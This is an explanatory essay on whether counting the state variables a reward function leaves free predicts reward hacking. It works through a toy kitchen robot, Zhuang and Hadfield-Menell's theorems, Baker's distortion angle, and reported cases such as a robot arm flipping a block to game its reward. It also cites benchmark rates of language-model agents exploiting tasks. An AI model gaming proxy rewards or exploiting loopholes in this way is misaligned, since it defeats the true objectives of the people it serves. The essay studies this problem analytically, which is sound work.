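# Counting the State Variables a Reward Function Leaves Unconstrained

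## The claim that unmentioned variables become loopholes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated room or a real kitchen, and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happens there. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. The reward function is the rule that turns events in the environment into that number, and a person usually has to write or choose it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

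A state is a full description of the environment at one moment. Each quantity in that description is a state variable, such as the position of a door, the temperature of an oven, or the contents of a file. Few reward functions depend on all of them. The mug reward depends on where the mug is and whether it is whole, but not on whether the fridge is open. A variable is constrained if changing its value changes the reward, and free if it can change without affecting the reward.

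The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The agent trains on a proxy reward, which stands in for the true objective but can differ from it. In another household case from Dharna and colleagues, the owner wants a clean house with everything where it belongs, while the robot's reward rises as visible clutter falls. The robot can collect that reward by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Hiding things is a loophole, which is a behaviour available to the agent that scores at least as well as the intended solution on the proxy reward and worse on the true objective.

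The claim is that the more variables a reward leaves free, the more loopholes an agent will find. If that were right, a designer could estimate the danger of a training environment before training by counting those variables.

### Russell's statement and where it comes from

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a much-quoted form of the idea in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He writes that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad. Russell likens this to the story of King Midas, who got what he asked for and starved as a result.

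The sentence first appeared on the website Edge in November 2014, in Russell's reply to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Lanier had argued that the mythology around AI does more damage than the algorithms do, and that worry about autonomous machines distracts from the physical devices through which any harm would have to come. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Russell advised, summarised his reply a few weeks later in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). According to the summary, he held that nobody needs a proof of catastrophe, only a convincing argument that the possibility is more than infinitesimal.

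Russell's statement about n and k is an observation in a short public comment that includes no supporting theorem or experiment. He says "often" without specifying how often or under what conditions. He makes a claim about the values that ignored variables take, but he does not say that the number of ignored variables, n minus k, predicts how many loopholes there are or how much harm follows. That further claim would need separate support.

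Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe the same gap from the designer's side in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, arguing that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to everything else in it. For example, a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water standing in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it. But the room also holds electrical sockets that can short out, walls that can get scratched and many other things the robot could damage, and it may not be feasible to list them all. Side effects are changes like these, which the agent makes to things its task did not mention.

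Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, describes a closely related but different problem. Amodei and colleagues illustrate it with an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for using cleaning supplies, because a robot that uses more bleach has ordinarily cleaned more. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain. The problem there is with a variable the reward measures, whereas Russell's statement is about the variables it leaves out. His later summary in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) allows for both, since it refers to the difficulty of specifying objectives "completely and correctly". A count of free variables is relevant only to incompleteness, such as omitting the vase, and not to incorrectness, such as rewarding bleach use.

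### A kitchen with ten variables

Suppose ten yes/no variables completely describe a kitchen robot's world. The robot's reward depends only on the state at the end of the evening, and is highest whenever three of the variables have the required values.

| State variable | Needed for top reward | What the household wants |
|---|---|---|
| Plates washed | yes | yes |
| Plates in the cupboard | yes | yes |
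| Counter clear | yes | yes |
| Burner off | either | yes |
| Tap off | either | yes |
| Fridge shut | either | yes |
| Vase whole | either | yes |
| Window open | either | either |
| Radio on | either | either |
| Chairs tucked in | either | either |

Ten yes/no variables give 2^10 = 1,024 possible states. Fixing three of them leaves seven free, so 2^7 = 128 end states earn the same top reward. If each of the seven can change without affecting the others, the kitchen has seven degrees of freedom, meaning seven independent ways for its state to change without changing the reward. The household cares about four of the seven and accepts either value for the window, the radio and the chairs, so 2^3 = 8 of the 128 states are acceptable. The other 120 earn the top reward with a burner lit, a tap running, a fridge open, a vase broken, or some combination of these.

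The kitchen example leaves out the part of Russell's statement about extreme values, because its variables are yes/no. Extremes require graded quantities, such as litres of water or degrees of heat. The mathematical models of extremal Goodhart use such quantities, and in them a proxy tracks the true objective in ordinary states but fails in extreme ones. The robot's reward is also capped. A robot that earned a point for every clean plate, without limit, would have more reason to disrupt the rest of the kitchen.

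### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that more free variables make an environment riskier could mean any of the following:

- More free variables mean more states with equal reward.
- More free variables mean more loopholes.
- More free variables mean worse results from a given agent.

The claim about equal reward is true by arithmetic. Each additional free yes/no variable doubles the number of top-scoring states, from 128 to 256 to 512, whether the robot is clever, clumsy or absent. But the claim isn't very informative, because the share of those states that are acceptable depends on how many of the free variables matter to somebody, not on how many there are in total. Suppose there are n variables, k of them constrained, and the household cares about m of the free ones, each of which has one acceptable value. Then 2^(n−k) states earn the top reward and 2^(n−k−m) of those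 are acceptable, so the acceptable share is 2^(−m). In the kitchen m is 4, so the share is one in sixteen. Adding a second radio that the household doesn't care about doubles the number of top-scoring states but leaves the share unchanged. Adding a gas valve that ought to be closed lowers the share to one in thirty-two.

A bad state that earns equal reward is a loophole only if the agent can bring it about, and some of the 120 bad states may be out of its reach. If the vase stands on a shelf above the robot's arm, and nothing the robot does can shake it down, then the variable is free and the household cares about it, but it supplies no loophole. The number of loopholes also depends on what counts as one. Four things can go wrong in the kitchen, which make fifteen combinations, or 120 states once every setting of the window, radio and chairs is listed. Reports of "four loopholes" and "120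 loopholes" may therefore describe the same room.

Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be much more likely in complex environments. They also expect the probability that a viable reward hack exists to rise greatly with the complexity of the agent and its available strategies, just as the probability of bugs rises with the complexity of a program. Both expectations are plausible, but the support for them is analogy and example, and "complexity" here covers the agent as well as the environment. If exploitation became more common as both grew more complex, we still wouldn't know how much of the increase was due to free variables.

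The claim about worse results needs the most evidence, because it depends on what the agent does. Suppose the evening begins with the burner off, the tap off, the fridge shut and the vase whole, and only the plates and the counter need attention. The robot would get no reward for lighting the burner. It may well wash up, put the plates away, clear the counter and stop in an acceptable state, although 120 bad states would have given it the same reward. A robot that picked at random among the 128 states would end in an acceptable one one time in sixteen. Trained agents fit neither case well, because they don't choose at random and they leave things alone only when doing so doesn't reduce their reward.

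Protecting an unmentioned variable often does lower the robot's reward. If the robot gets a small bonus for finishing early, every second it spends shutting the fridge or turning off the tap lowers its total. The fridge and the tap are now linked to the reward through time, a shared resource, so leaving the fridge open or the tap running raises the score even though the designer never mentioned either. Amodei and colleagues make the same point about the vase when they warn that an agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" on its task. Without some such link, the robot has no motive to disturb a variable that the reward leaves out.

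*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Picking the block up and placing it was fairly hard, so the agent flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top. The reward did not require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, or its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The block's orientation was an unmentioned variable, and changing it let the agent raise its reward without stacking the blocks.

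Whether a loophole gets exploited also depends on the agent. Krakovna and colleagues point out that even when a reward is only slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and ends up closer to what the designer had in mind. The environment, the reward and the available loopholes are the same in both cases, but the optimisation pressure differs, meaning how hard and how competently the agent searches for higher reward.

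Difficulty can have a similar effect. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares standard tasks for language-model agents with harder versions that have more steps, more data or tighter budgets, but the same opportunities for cheating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 exploited none of the standard tasks and 1.2% of the hard ones, while the rate for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 rose from 0.6% to 3.4%. These rates are small, but they are enough to show that two of the claims are distinct, because results got worse without any increase in loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar rise with difficulty in most of its pairings of models with puzzle games.

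Loopholes do exist. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by 2020, and Dharna and colleagues add 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented, from the work of more than 100 researchers. These collections show that agents in many fields find behaviour their designers did not intend, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Researchers write up the training runs that surprised them, and there is no matching collection of runs in large, loosely specified environments where nothing odd happened.

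### Why an experimenter would want the number

Suppose an experimenter trains the same kind of agent in the ten-variable kitchen and in a furnished one with forty variables, using the same three-variable reward in both. The agent does more damage in the furnished kitchen. To claim that the richer environment was riskier, she needs a measure of richness that does not depend on the damage. If she called a kitchen rich because agents exploit it, she would be reasoning in a circle when she used its richness to explain the exploitation. She can instead count the free variables before training starts, which gives seven in the first kitchen and thirty-seven in the furnished one, and then check whether exploitation rises with that number, levels off, or stays flat.

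The comparison is fair only if the two kitchens are otherwise alike, and they tend not to be. A furnished kitchen is probably harder to work in, with more to steer around and more steps between the sink and the cupboard. Since difficulty alone can raise the rate of exploitation, the researcher would have to add variables without making the washing-up harder, or make the bare kitchen equally hard. She would also want to know whether the thirty additional variables matter little, like the state of a radio, or a lot, like the state of a gas valve. In programming tasks, where the reward often comes from running a set of tests, the share of the code that the tests execute already provides a rough count of this kind.

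A more basic difficulty is that the count depends on how the designer describes the kitchen. This is easy to miss in the example because somebody chose its ten variables in advance. Another designer could describe the same kitchen by replacing "counter clear" with twenty variables, one for each patch of worktop, or by recording the burner's temperature instead of whether it is on or off. Amodei and colleagues met the same problem when they considered penalising an agent for any change to its environment, because a spinning fan can be either a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the state is represented.

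## Ways of counting what a reward leaves free

A designer has to choose a description of the environment before she can count anything. The simplest measure is then the variable count, n − k, which is the total number of state variables minus the number the reward constrains. In the kitchen example, it is seven. She can work it out by reading the reward function, without running a robot or asking the household anything.

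*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a count that resembles n − k but includes only attributes the person is assumed to care about. The state has L such attributes, the proxy reward depends on J of them, and the paper calls the other L − J "unmentioned". In the kitchen, the household doesn't care about the window, the radio or the chairs, so L leaves them out. That makes L seven and L − J four. A result about L − J therefore doesn't automatically apply to n − k.

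*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) counts the variables that change rather than all those that could. It defines the side effects of a skill, a learned routine aimed at a few target variables, as the expected number of other variables that differ between the skill's start and end. If a robot washes the dishes and changes nothing else, it has no side effects, even though its reward leaves seven variables free.

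### Several variables, one constraint

Let x and y be the litres of water in two sinks and z the temperature of the room, and let the reward depend only on the total, x + y. Two of the three variables appear in the reward, so n − k = 3 − 2 = 1. But the reward fixes only one combination of x and y, so the state can change in two independent ways at the same reward: the temperature can change, and the robot can move water from one sink to the other.

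The dimension count handles this case. The designer differentiates each quantity that enters the reward with respect to each of the n state variables and puts the results in a matrix D, with one row per quantity and one column per variable. The rank of D is its number of linearly independent rows, and the number of free dimensions is n − rank(D). Here the only quantity is x + y, so D is the single row (1, 1, 0), its rank is 1, and two dimensions are free. They are (0, 0, 1), which changes the temperature, and (1, −1, 0), which raises the value for one sink and lowers it for the other by the same amount.

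The rows are for the quantities rather than the final score because the score's derivative can be zero even where the reward fixes every variable. For example, the reward −(x − 1)² − (y − 2)² is highest only at x = 1, y = 2, but its derivative there is zero, so a designer who used the score would conclude that both variables were free. Using x and y as the quantities gives a rank of 2, meaning neither variable is free, which is correct at the peak. Below the peak, the robot can still trade a worse x for a better y at an equal score, so the count of free dimensions there is only a lower bound.

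The dimension count applies only to smooth quantities and only near one state. For example, if the reward for a warm oven stops rising at 200 degrees, the temperature is constrained below that point and free above it. The count also does not measure how far a free variable can move, so a drawer that can slide by a millimetre and a sink that can flood the house each add one to it.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the state of the world from quantities computed from it. One of its models represents the world as n numbers between 0 and 1 and treats n as the degrees of freedom of the whole world, before any reward has fixed part of it. In another, the things people care about are functions of the world state, such as happiness or the number of cats. A reward that mentions one such attribute might depend on many of the underlying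 variables while fixing only one dimension.

### Counting states, and weighting them

The designer can also count states directly. If N(r) is the number of reachable states with reward r, the state count is log2 N(r). In the kitchen it is log2 128 = 7. The logarithm keeps the number manageable, since another independent, free yes/no variable doubles N(r) but adds only one to the state count.

The entropy count gives more weight to states that occur more often. Its formula is H(S|R) = −Σ p(s, r) log2 p(s|r), where p(s, r) is the probability that state s occurs with reward r, and p(s|r) is the probability of the state once the reward is known. The result, in bits, is roughly the average number of yes/no questions someone who knows the reward would need to ask to identify the state. If all 128 top-scoring states are equally likely, the entropy is 7 bits. This is different from using bits to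 measure how much a designer has to specify. Unlike the other counts, the entropy count depends on how the agent behaves.

The tap contributes zero bits of entropy if a robot leaves it running every evening, just as it does if the robot always turns it off. Training that finds a loophole and exploits it reliably may therefore lower the entropy. An experimenter who wants to predict exploitation should measure entropy before training, but an untrained agent may almost never reach the complex states that contain loopholes.

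*Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) takes a related approach, training a model to split its internal representation into two parts. One part fully determines the reward, and the other has zero mutual information with it, so knowing the second part alone doesn't help predict the reward. Both conditions are needed. Suppose the reward is 1 when two switches match and 0 otherwise, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. The switches together determine the reward, but each one alone has zero mutual information with it.

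### What changes when the description changes

Suppose the designer records the two sinks by their total, u = x + y, and their difference, v = x − y. Only u then appears in the reward, so n − k rises from 1 to 2 even though the physical state is the same. The dimension count is 2 in both cases, because a smooth, reversible change of coordinates does not change the rank.

Other counts do better under other redescriptions. The table below lists some invented changes to the kitchen. The entropy covers only evenings that earn the top reward. In the first four rows, all reachable top-scoring states are equally likely.

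| Kitchen | n − k | State count | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Tap recorded twice, as handle position and as water flow | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Burner recorded at eight heat settings | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Vase whole and out of the robot's reach | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Burner, tap, fridge and vase each right on 99% of evenings | 7 | 7 | 3.3 |

Recording the tap twice replaces one variable with two that always agree, which increases n − k but adds no reachable states. Recording the burner more finely adds reachable states without changing n − k. Only the vase row describes a different kitchen, and n − k is the only count that does not change in that row.

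Penalties for side effects have the same weakness, as the spinning fan example showed. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, discusses Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to measure differences in a large number of variables and describes it as probably sensitive to the choice of variables and distance measure. No count avoids this problem entirely, but an experimenter can at least fix the description before training, remove duplicates, and use the same level of detail in every environment she compares.

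### From free to exploitable

Most free variables never create a loophole. A free variable can create one only if the agent can change it, people care about its value, and it is coupled to the reward, meaning that changing it raises the reward through a shared resource or a causal path. A variable can be both free and coupled. For example, when the agent loses points for taking time, the tap is coupled to the reward through the clock, but it is still free because its position doesn't affect the score if everything else, including the clock, stays fixed.

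Suppose the kitchen robot earns 100 points for its three jobs and loses one point for every ten seconds it takes. Clearing the counter includes putting the milk back in the fridge. All the numbers below are invented.

| Free variable | Within reach? | Valued? | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burner | yes | yes | lighting it costs 0.5 |
| Tap | yes | yes | leaving it running saves 0.3 |
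| Fridge | yes | yes | leaving it open saves 0.4 |
| Vase | no | yes | none |
| Window | yes | no | opening it costs 0.6 |
| Radio | yes | no | switching it on costs 0.2 |
| Chairs | yes | no | leaving them out saves 1.2 |

Seven variables are free, and six of those are within reach. The household cares about three of the six, and two of the three, the tap and the fridge, are coupled to the reward. Only these two are exploitable. The chairs offer the largest saving, but nobody minds where they end up. If the designer drops the time penalty, the number of exploitable variables falls from two to zero while n − k stays at seven. So n − k gives at most an upper limit on the number of free variables that can cause trouble, and it may be very loose.

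Published models treat these conditions separately. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025) gives a small example in which variable s3 affects s2 at the next step, and only s2 directly affects the reward. So s3 has a causal path to the reward, but the agent's action doesn't affect s3. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the coupling comes from a limit on which states are physically possible, so raising one attribute leaves less room to raise another.

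*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) contains the closest thing to the whole filter. A simulated robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it, while slower ones involve moving boxes or opening a door, and the robot doesn't know which of these changes its user would mind. In the paper, a feature is relevant if the robot's best plan would change it under some set of answers from the user. The carpet, two of the boxes (b1 and b2) and one door (d2) are relevant. Box b3 and door d3 are not, because no best plan would change them, whatever the user's answers.

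That single test covers both reach and coupling, leaving only the question of value for a person to answer. It makes sense to run the test first because a computer can check reach and coupling with little computation, whereas the authors say asking the user about every feature would be "unbearably tedious". They also note that the variables are not independent. Asking about the boxes makes sense only if the robot may open door d2, and a user might accept open interior doors if the exterior ones stay shut. An experimenter who applies the filter to one variable at a time will miss these conditions.

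### A procedure for a simulator

An experimenter with full access to a simulator can do much of this automatically.

1. List the factored state, which is the state broken into separate variables together with a record of what influences each.
2. Save a state, change one variable to another permitted value, leave the rest alone, and recompute the reward. Repeat from many saved states.
3. Change variables in pairs, and then in larger groups.
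4. Let a capable agent plan the whole task twice, once with permission to change a given variable and once without, and compare the returns. The return is the total reward over a run.
5. Ask people about the variables for which permission raised the return.

*From Pixels to Factors* (2025) gives the usual formal definition of a factored state. The probability of the next state is a product of terms, one per variable, and each term depends only on the agent's action and the variables needed to predict that term's variable. This structure helps identify which variables are within the agent's reach, since the agent cannot control a variable that no action influences, directly or through other variables.

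Changing one variable at a time can undercount or overcount the free variables. With the two sinks, changing either x or y alone alters the reward, so both look constrained, even though a change in one can offset a change in the other. Suppose instead that the reward requires at least one of two lamps to be lit, and both are. Switching off either lamp leaves the reward unchanged, so both look free, but switching off both would lose the reward. Testing pairs catches both mistakes, but the number of tests grows quickly. Ten variables make 45 pairs and forty make 780. Testing every combination of forty yes/no variables would mean checking more than a trillion settings.

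Comparing two plans measures coupling directly. If the robot's best return is 0.3 points higher when it may leave the tap running, protecting the tap lowers its best return by 0.3 points. Starting the agent in an already changed state and letting it finish would not measure this correctly, because the result would leave out any return the agent loses by making the change itself.

Zhang and colleagues compute plans of this kind by forbidding the robot to enter any state in which a locked feature has changed. Their algorithm starts with none of the doubtful features locked and finds the route across the carpet. It then locks the carpet and solves again, which adds box b1 and door d2 to the list of relevant features. It continues until it finds no new features and has solved or skipped every subset of the list. In this example it could skip 11 of the 16 subsets because an earlier solution covered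 them. In the worst case, the number of plans still doubles with each relevant feature. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot has an exact model of its world, and they warn that the underlying calculation can become intractable in large environments.

### Where the procedure breaks

If the agent learns from images, there may be no list of variables to start from. An experimenter can edit the underlying state of a simulator that renders images, but a camera in a real kitchen provides only pixels, and changing one pixel is not the same as moving a cup. Researchers therefore try to learn the variables from images. *From Pixels to Factors* looks for variables that the agent can control independently, and *CF-JEPA* (2026) separates the part of the state that actions influence from the part that evolves by itself, using only images that both parts jointly produce. Such methods could supply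 a list, but the variables on it, and therefore the count, would depend on the learning algorithm.

Rewards that depend on history cause a different problem. Suppose the robot loses points for every splash during the evening, and the floor is dry again by the end. Editing the final state will not reveal that splashes matter. The experimenter can fix this by adding a running total of splashes to the state. But if the reward depends on the order of events, she may have to store the whole history, so n grows with the length of the run.

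A learned reward model is a program trained to predict how highly people would rate a result. A small change to nearly any input is likely to shift its output a little, so under a strict test almost no variable is free, and k equals or nearly equals n. The experimenter can ignore shifts below some threshold, but the count then depends on the threshold. Some of her edited states may also be unlike anything in the model's training data, in which case the change in score is weak evidence of how people would rate them.

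The procedure fails at its first step when the agent has access to an open network, because the state then includes other people's computers. Nobody can list their contents or restore them to a saved condition, and changing them to see what happens would be the kind of side effect the experimenter is trying to avoid.

### Baker's angle

Economists have long studied a human version of this problem, in which an employer pays for something measurable but wants something broader. George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes a performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk. The relevant one here is distortion, which depends on the weights of the tasks rather than how many there are.

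Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, follow Baker and give a formula for the measure. Let f be the vector of how much a unit of effort on each task adds to what the employer values, and let g be the vector of how much it adds to measured performance. The angle θ between f and g satisfies cos θ = f·g / (|f||g|), where f·g is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |f| and |g| are the lengths of the vectors. The angle is zero when g is a positive multiple of f.

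Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives examples with two tasks. The angle between what the employer values and what the contract pays for is 45 degrees if the employer values both tasks and pays for one, or values one and pays for both. Counting variables gives one free variable in the first case and none in the second, although both contracts misdirect effort. If the employer values one task and pays only for the other, the angle is 90 degrees and the contract creates no value.

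*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) also derives an economic meaning for the cosine. Suppose effort a costs the worker |a|²/2, risk doesn't matter, and the employer pays s for each unit of measured performance. The worker then chooses effort a = sg, which produces a surplus of s(f·g) − s²|g|²/2. This surplus is largest when s = f·g/|g|², where it equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²). If the employer could pay directly for what it values, the surplus would be |f|²/2. The best contract on this measure therefore achieves a share cos²θ of the possible surplus.

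Suppose the household values a unit of effort at 3 for the burner, at 1 for each of the three jobs and for the tap, the fridge and the vase, and at 0 for everything else. These weights are invented too. The reward gives 1 for each job, and the designer can add one more item, either the burner or the fridge at the household's weight, or the radio at 1.

| Reward pays for | Free variables | Angle | Share of possible surplus |
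|---|---|---|---|
| Three jobs | 7 | 63° | 20% |
| Three jobs and the burner | 6 | 27° | 80% |
| Three jobs and the fridge | 6 | 59° | 27% |
| Three jobs and the radio | 6 | 67° | 15% |

Each addition lowers the number of unconstrained variables by one. Adding the burner nearly solves the problem, adding the fridge hardly helps, and adding the radio makes the outcome worse because the robot now spends effort on something nobody wants. If weights like these are realistic, two rewards with the same n − k can differ greatly in how well they direct an agent.

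The angle also depends on how the tasks are described. Budde gives an example with two tasks in which the employer values only one and the measure rewards both equally. The squared cosine is 1/2. But if doing either task makes the other easier, the true share of the surplus is 3/4, because the employer would have wanted some of both anyway. Redefining the tasks can correct the cosine, but one of the new tasks then includes a negative amount of an old one, which is hard to interpret. Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, finds that the best measure is weighted towards tasks the worker finds easy. In the discussion-paper version, Schnedler shows that a perfectly aligned measure is guaranteed to outperform an equally responsive unaligned one only if all tasks are equally difficult and don't affect one another.

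A more practical problem is that computing the angle requires f, the weights of the true objective, and a designer who could write those down would have less need of a proxy. She can't rely on past correlation between the proxy and what she wants instead, because that correlation can change once the proxy is rewarded. Gibbons points out that a division's earnings and its firm's share price may rise and fall together with the business cycle, even though paying managers for earnings encourages them to neglect the long run. Similarly, test scores can be informative about a school until teachers have a reason to teach to the test. *A general test for distortions in performance measures* estimates how the association between a measure and the organisation's true goal changes once the organisation introduces the measure. This requires data on the goal but no list of variables or weights.

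## Mathematical models in which ignored variables go to extremes

A designer cannot predict from a count or an angle where an optimiser will take the variables her reward leaves out. Russell claimed that it will often take them to extreme values, but he gave no proof. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of his claim for a world in which everything people value competes for the same limited resources. In models without that competition, the ignored variables may drift instead.

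### A shared budget

The model describes each state of the world, s, by L attributes. The true objective is a person's utility, U(s), which rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so more of any attribute uses up more of a common budget. Each attribute i also has a lower bound, b_i.

The designer gives the robot a proxy utility that depends on only J of the L attributes and increases with each of them. The robot starts from some initial state and moves continuously through feasible states until its proxy utility reaches the highest feasible value or gets as close to it as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route, so their results don't depend on how the robot searches.

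According to Theorem 1, if the robot settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its bound. The robot could lower it slightly, which would free part of the budget without changing the proxy utility. It could then use that part on an attribute the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy utility, so it would not have settled at that state.

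The proof relies on the shared budget, which couples every omitted attribute to the reward. In the kitchen, the time penalty did not couple the vase or the burner in this way, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The theorem also does not show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that it "may not even be suboptimal", since the resources an attribute uses could produce more value elsewhere.

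### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 concerns the size of the loss. It gives two conditions under which the robot's optimisation eventually takes utility below a chosen level u, however low. First, for every value of u, the states that fit the budget and have utility of at least u must form a compact set, meaning one that is bounded and includes its own edges. In practice, if the world moves far enough in any direction, it either exceeds the budget or becomes worse than u. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a lower bound that is low enough for the chosen u.

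The proof extends the previous one. By compactness, the set of states with utility of at least u contains a state with the highest proxy utility in that set. If the lower bound leaves room, the robot can still lower an omitted attribute from there and raise a mentioned one. The new state has a higher proxy utility than any state in the set, so its utility must be below u. A robot that maximizes proxy utility will therefore leave the set.

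Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, the budget requires 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the proxy is x alone. The best feasible state has both attributes at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A robot maximizing the proxy ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, for a total of 4.25.

Changing the lower bound on beauty shows what Theorem 2 adds: the robot gives up any amount of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness. If beauty could fall to −10, the robot would lower it that far to raise happiness only from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total would be −5.7. With a bound of −1,000, happiness would still be about 4.32 and the total would be about −996.

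Theorem 2 requires J to be less than L, but the size of the difference does not matter, so a proxy that covers 99 out of 100 attributes meets the requirement just as well as a proxy that covers one. The theorem therefore separates incomplete proxies from complete ones, but it would not explain a finding that damage rose steadily with the number of free variables. Proxies that mention every attribute fall outside the theorem, although they can still go wrong in other ways.

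### Neth's objections to the compactness condition

Neth argues that the compactness condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

The compactness condition is too weak because it does not ensure that utility falls. If both attributes in Neth's example start at 2, the robot raises total utility from 4 to 4.25, but if both start at 3, it lowers the total from 6 to 4.25. The condition holds in both cases. Neth is right about this, but his objection applies more to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's summary of their result than to the theorem. They claim in their introduction that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy, from any initial state, eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off. The theorem itself includes the condition on the lower bound, which a bound of zero does not meet here.

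The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If no state has utility below u, then the set of states with utility of at least u contains every state that fits the budget, and this set extends downwards without limit. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks the states in the same order. This changes neither the robot's behaviour nor the person's preferences between states, but compactness now fails.

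This objection is also correct, but a small repair handles Neth's example. The relevant half of the proof treats one level of utility at a time, and in the example the set is compact for every level above zero. With beauty's lower bound at −10, the rescaled utility ends at about 0.003, compared with 0.999 in the best state. Utility can't become arbitrarily low, but it can get as close to its worst level as the lower bound on beauty allows.

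Neth proposes other conditions. Minimal Balance requires every feasible state with the highest true utility to have some omitted attribute above its minimum. With Theorem 1, this implies that the robot fails to reach the best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and that its fall to the minimum would make things worse than before, whatever else improved. The robot must then leave the person worse off than at the start. Actual Balance holds when both attributes start at 3 and fails when both start at 2, whereas compactness does not distinguish these cases.

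Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, though. Under Theorem 1, every omitted attribute already ends up at its minimum, and Actual Balance adds that such a state is worse than the present one. A designer could still check the condition for each attribute she has left out. If it holds for even one, that is enough to predict a loss, so this condition is also a threshold. Neth adds that all these results describe the long run and can't be used to predict how soon the loss will come without further assumptions about the robot's route.

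### What two omissions cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designer values four attributes equally, so true utility is their sum: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can sum to at most 100, which represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, so L is 4 and J is 2.

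The squares increase with an attribute only when it isn't negative, so the example fits the model only if zero is the lower bound for all four attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but its loss can't be unlimited, because pushing diversity below zero would use up budget instead of freeing it.

The system starts with high diversity and well-being. Suppose those two attributes start at 7 and revenue and engagement start at 1, and the system raises revenue and engagement together while cutting diversity and well-being together.

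| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises to its maximum of 20 and then falls to 14.1, which is 29% below the maximum and lower than where it started. The last step, from the fourth row to the fifth, is the most wasteful, because the proxy gains only about 0.14 while true utility loses about 1.86.

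The example extends to other sizes with simple arithmetic, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't state the formula. With L equally valued attributes, the best state sets each to 10/√L, for a total utility of 10√L. Optimizing a proxy that adds up only J of them gives a total of 10√J, which is √(J/L) of the maximum. Omitting two attributes therefore loses 29% of the possible utility when L is 4 but only 1% when L is 100, where losing 29% would take fifty omissions. In this model, the loss depends on the share of valued attributes that the proxy omits, so the number of omissions predicts the loss only if L is fixed.

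The formula also depends on the attributes being equally valuable. Suppose one of the four is worth three times as much per unit as each of the others, and the proxy uses the correct weights for the attributes it includes. Leaving out the most valuable attribute loses 50% of the possible utility, whereas leaving out two of the others loses 9%. The share of possible utility achieved is the cosine of Baker's angle between the true weights and the proxy's weights, and √(J/L) is the special case in which all the true weights are equal. Budde's contracts gave the squared cosine because total effort could vary, whereas here the budget is fixed.

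Theorem 3 is about which attributes to include in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂s_i)/(∂C/∂s_i), which is roughly the utility gained per unit of budget the attribute uses. They assume the robot is efficient, so it reduces omitted attributes only as much as it must to raise the proxy. If the proxy includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, and values them as the person would with the others held at their current levels, then every sufficiently small improvement in the proxy also improves true utility.

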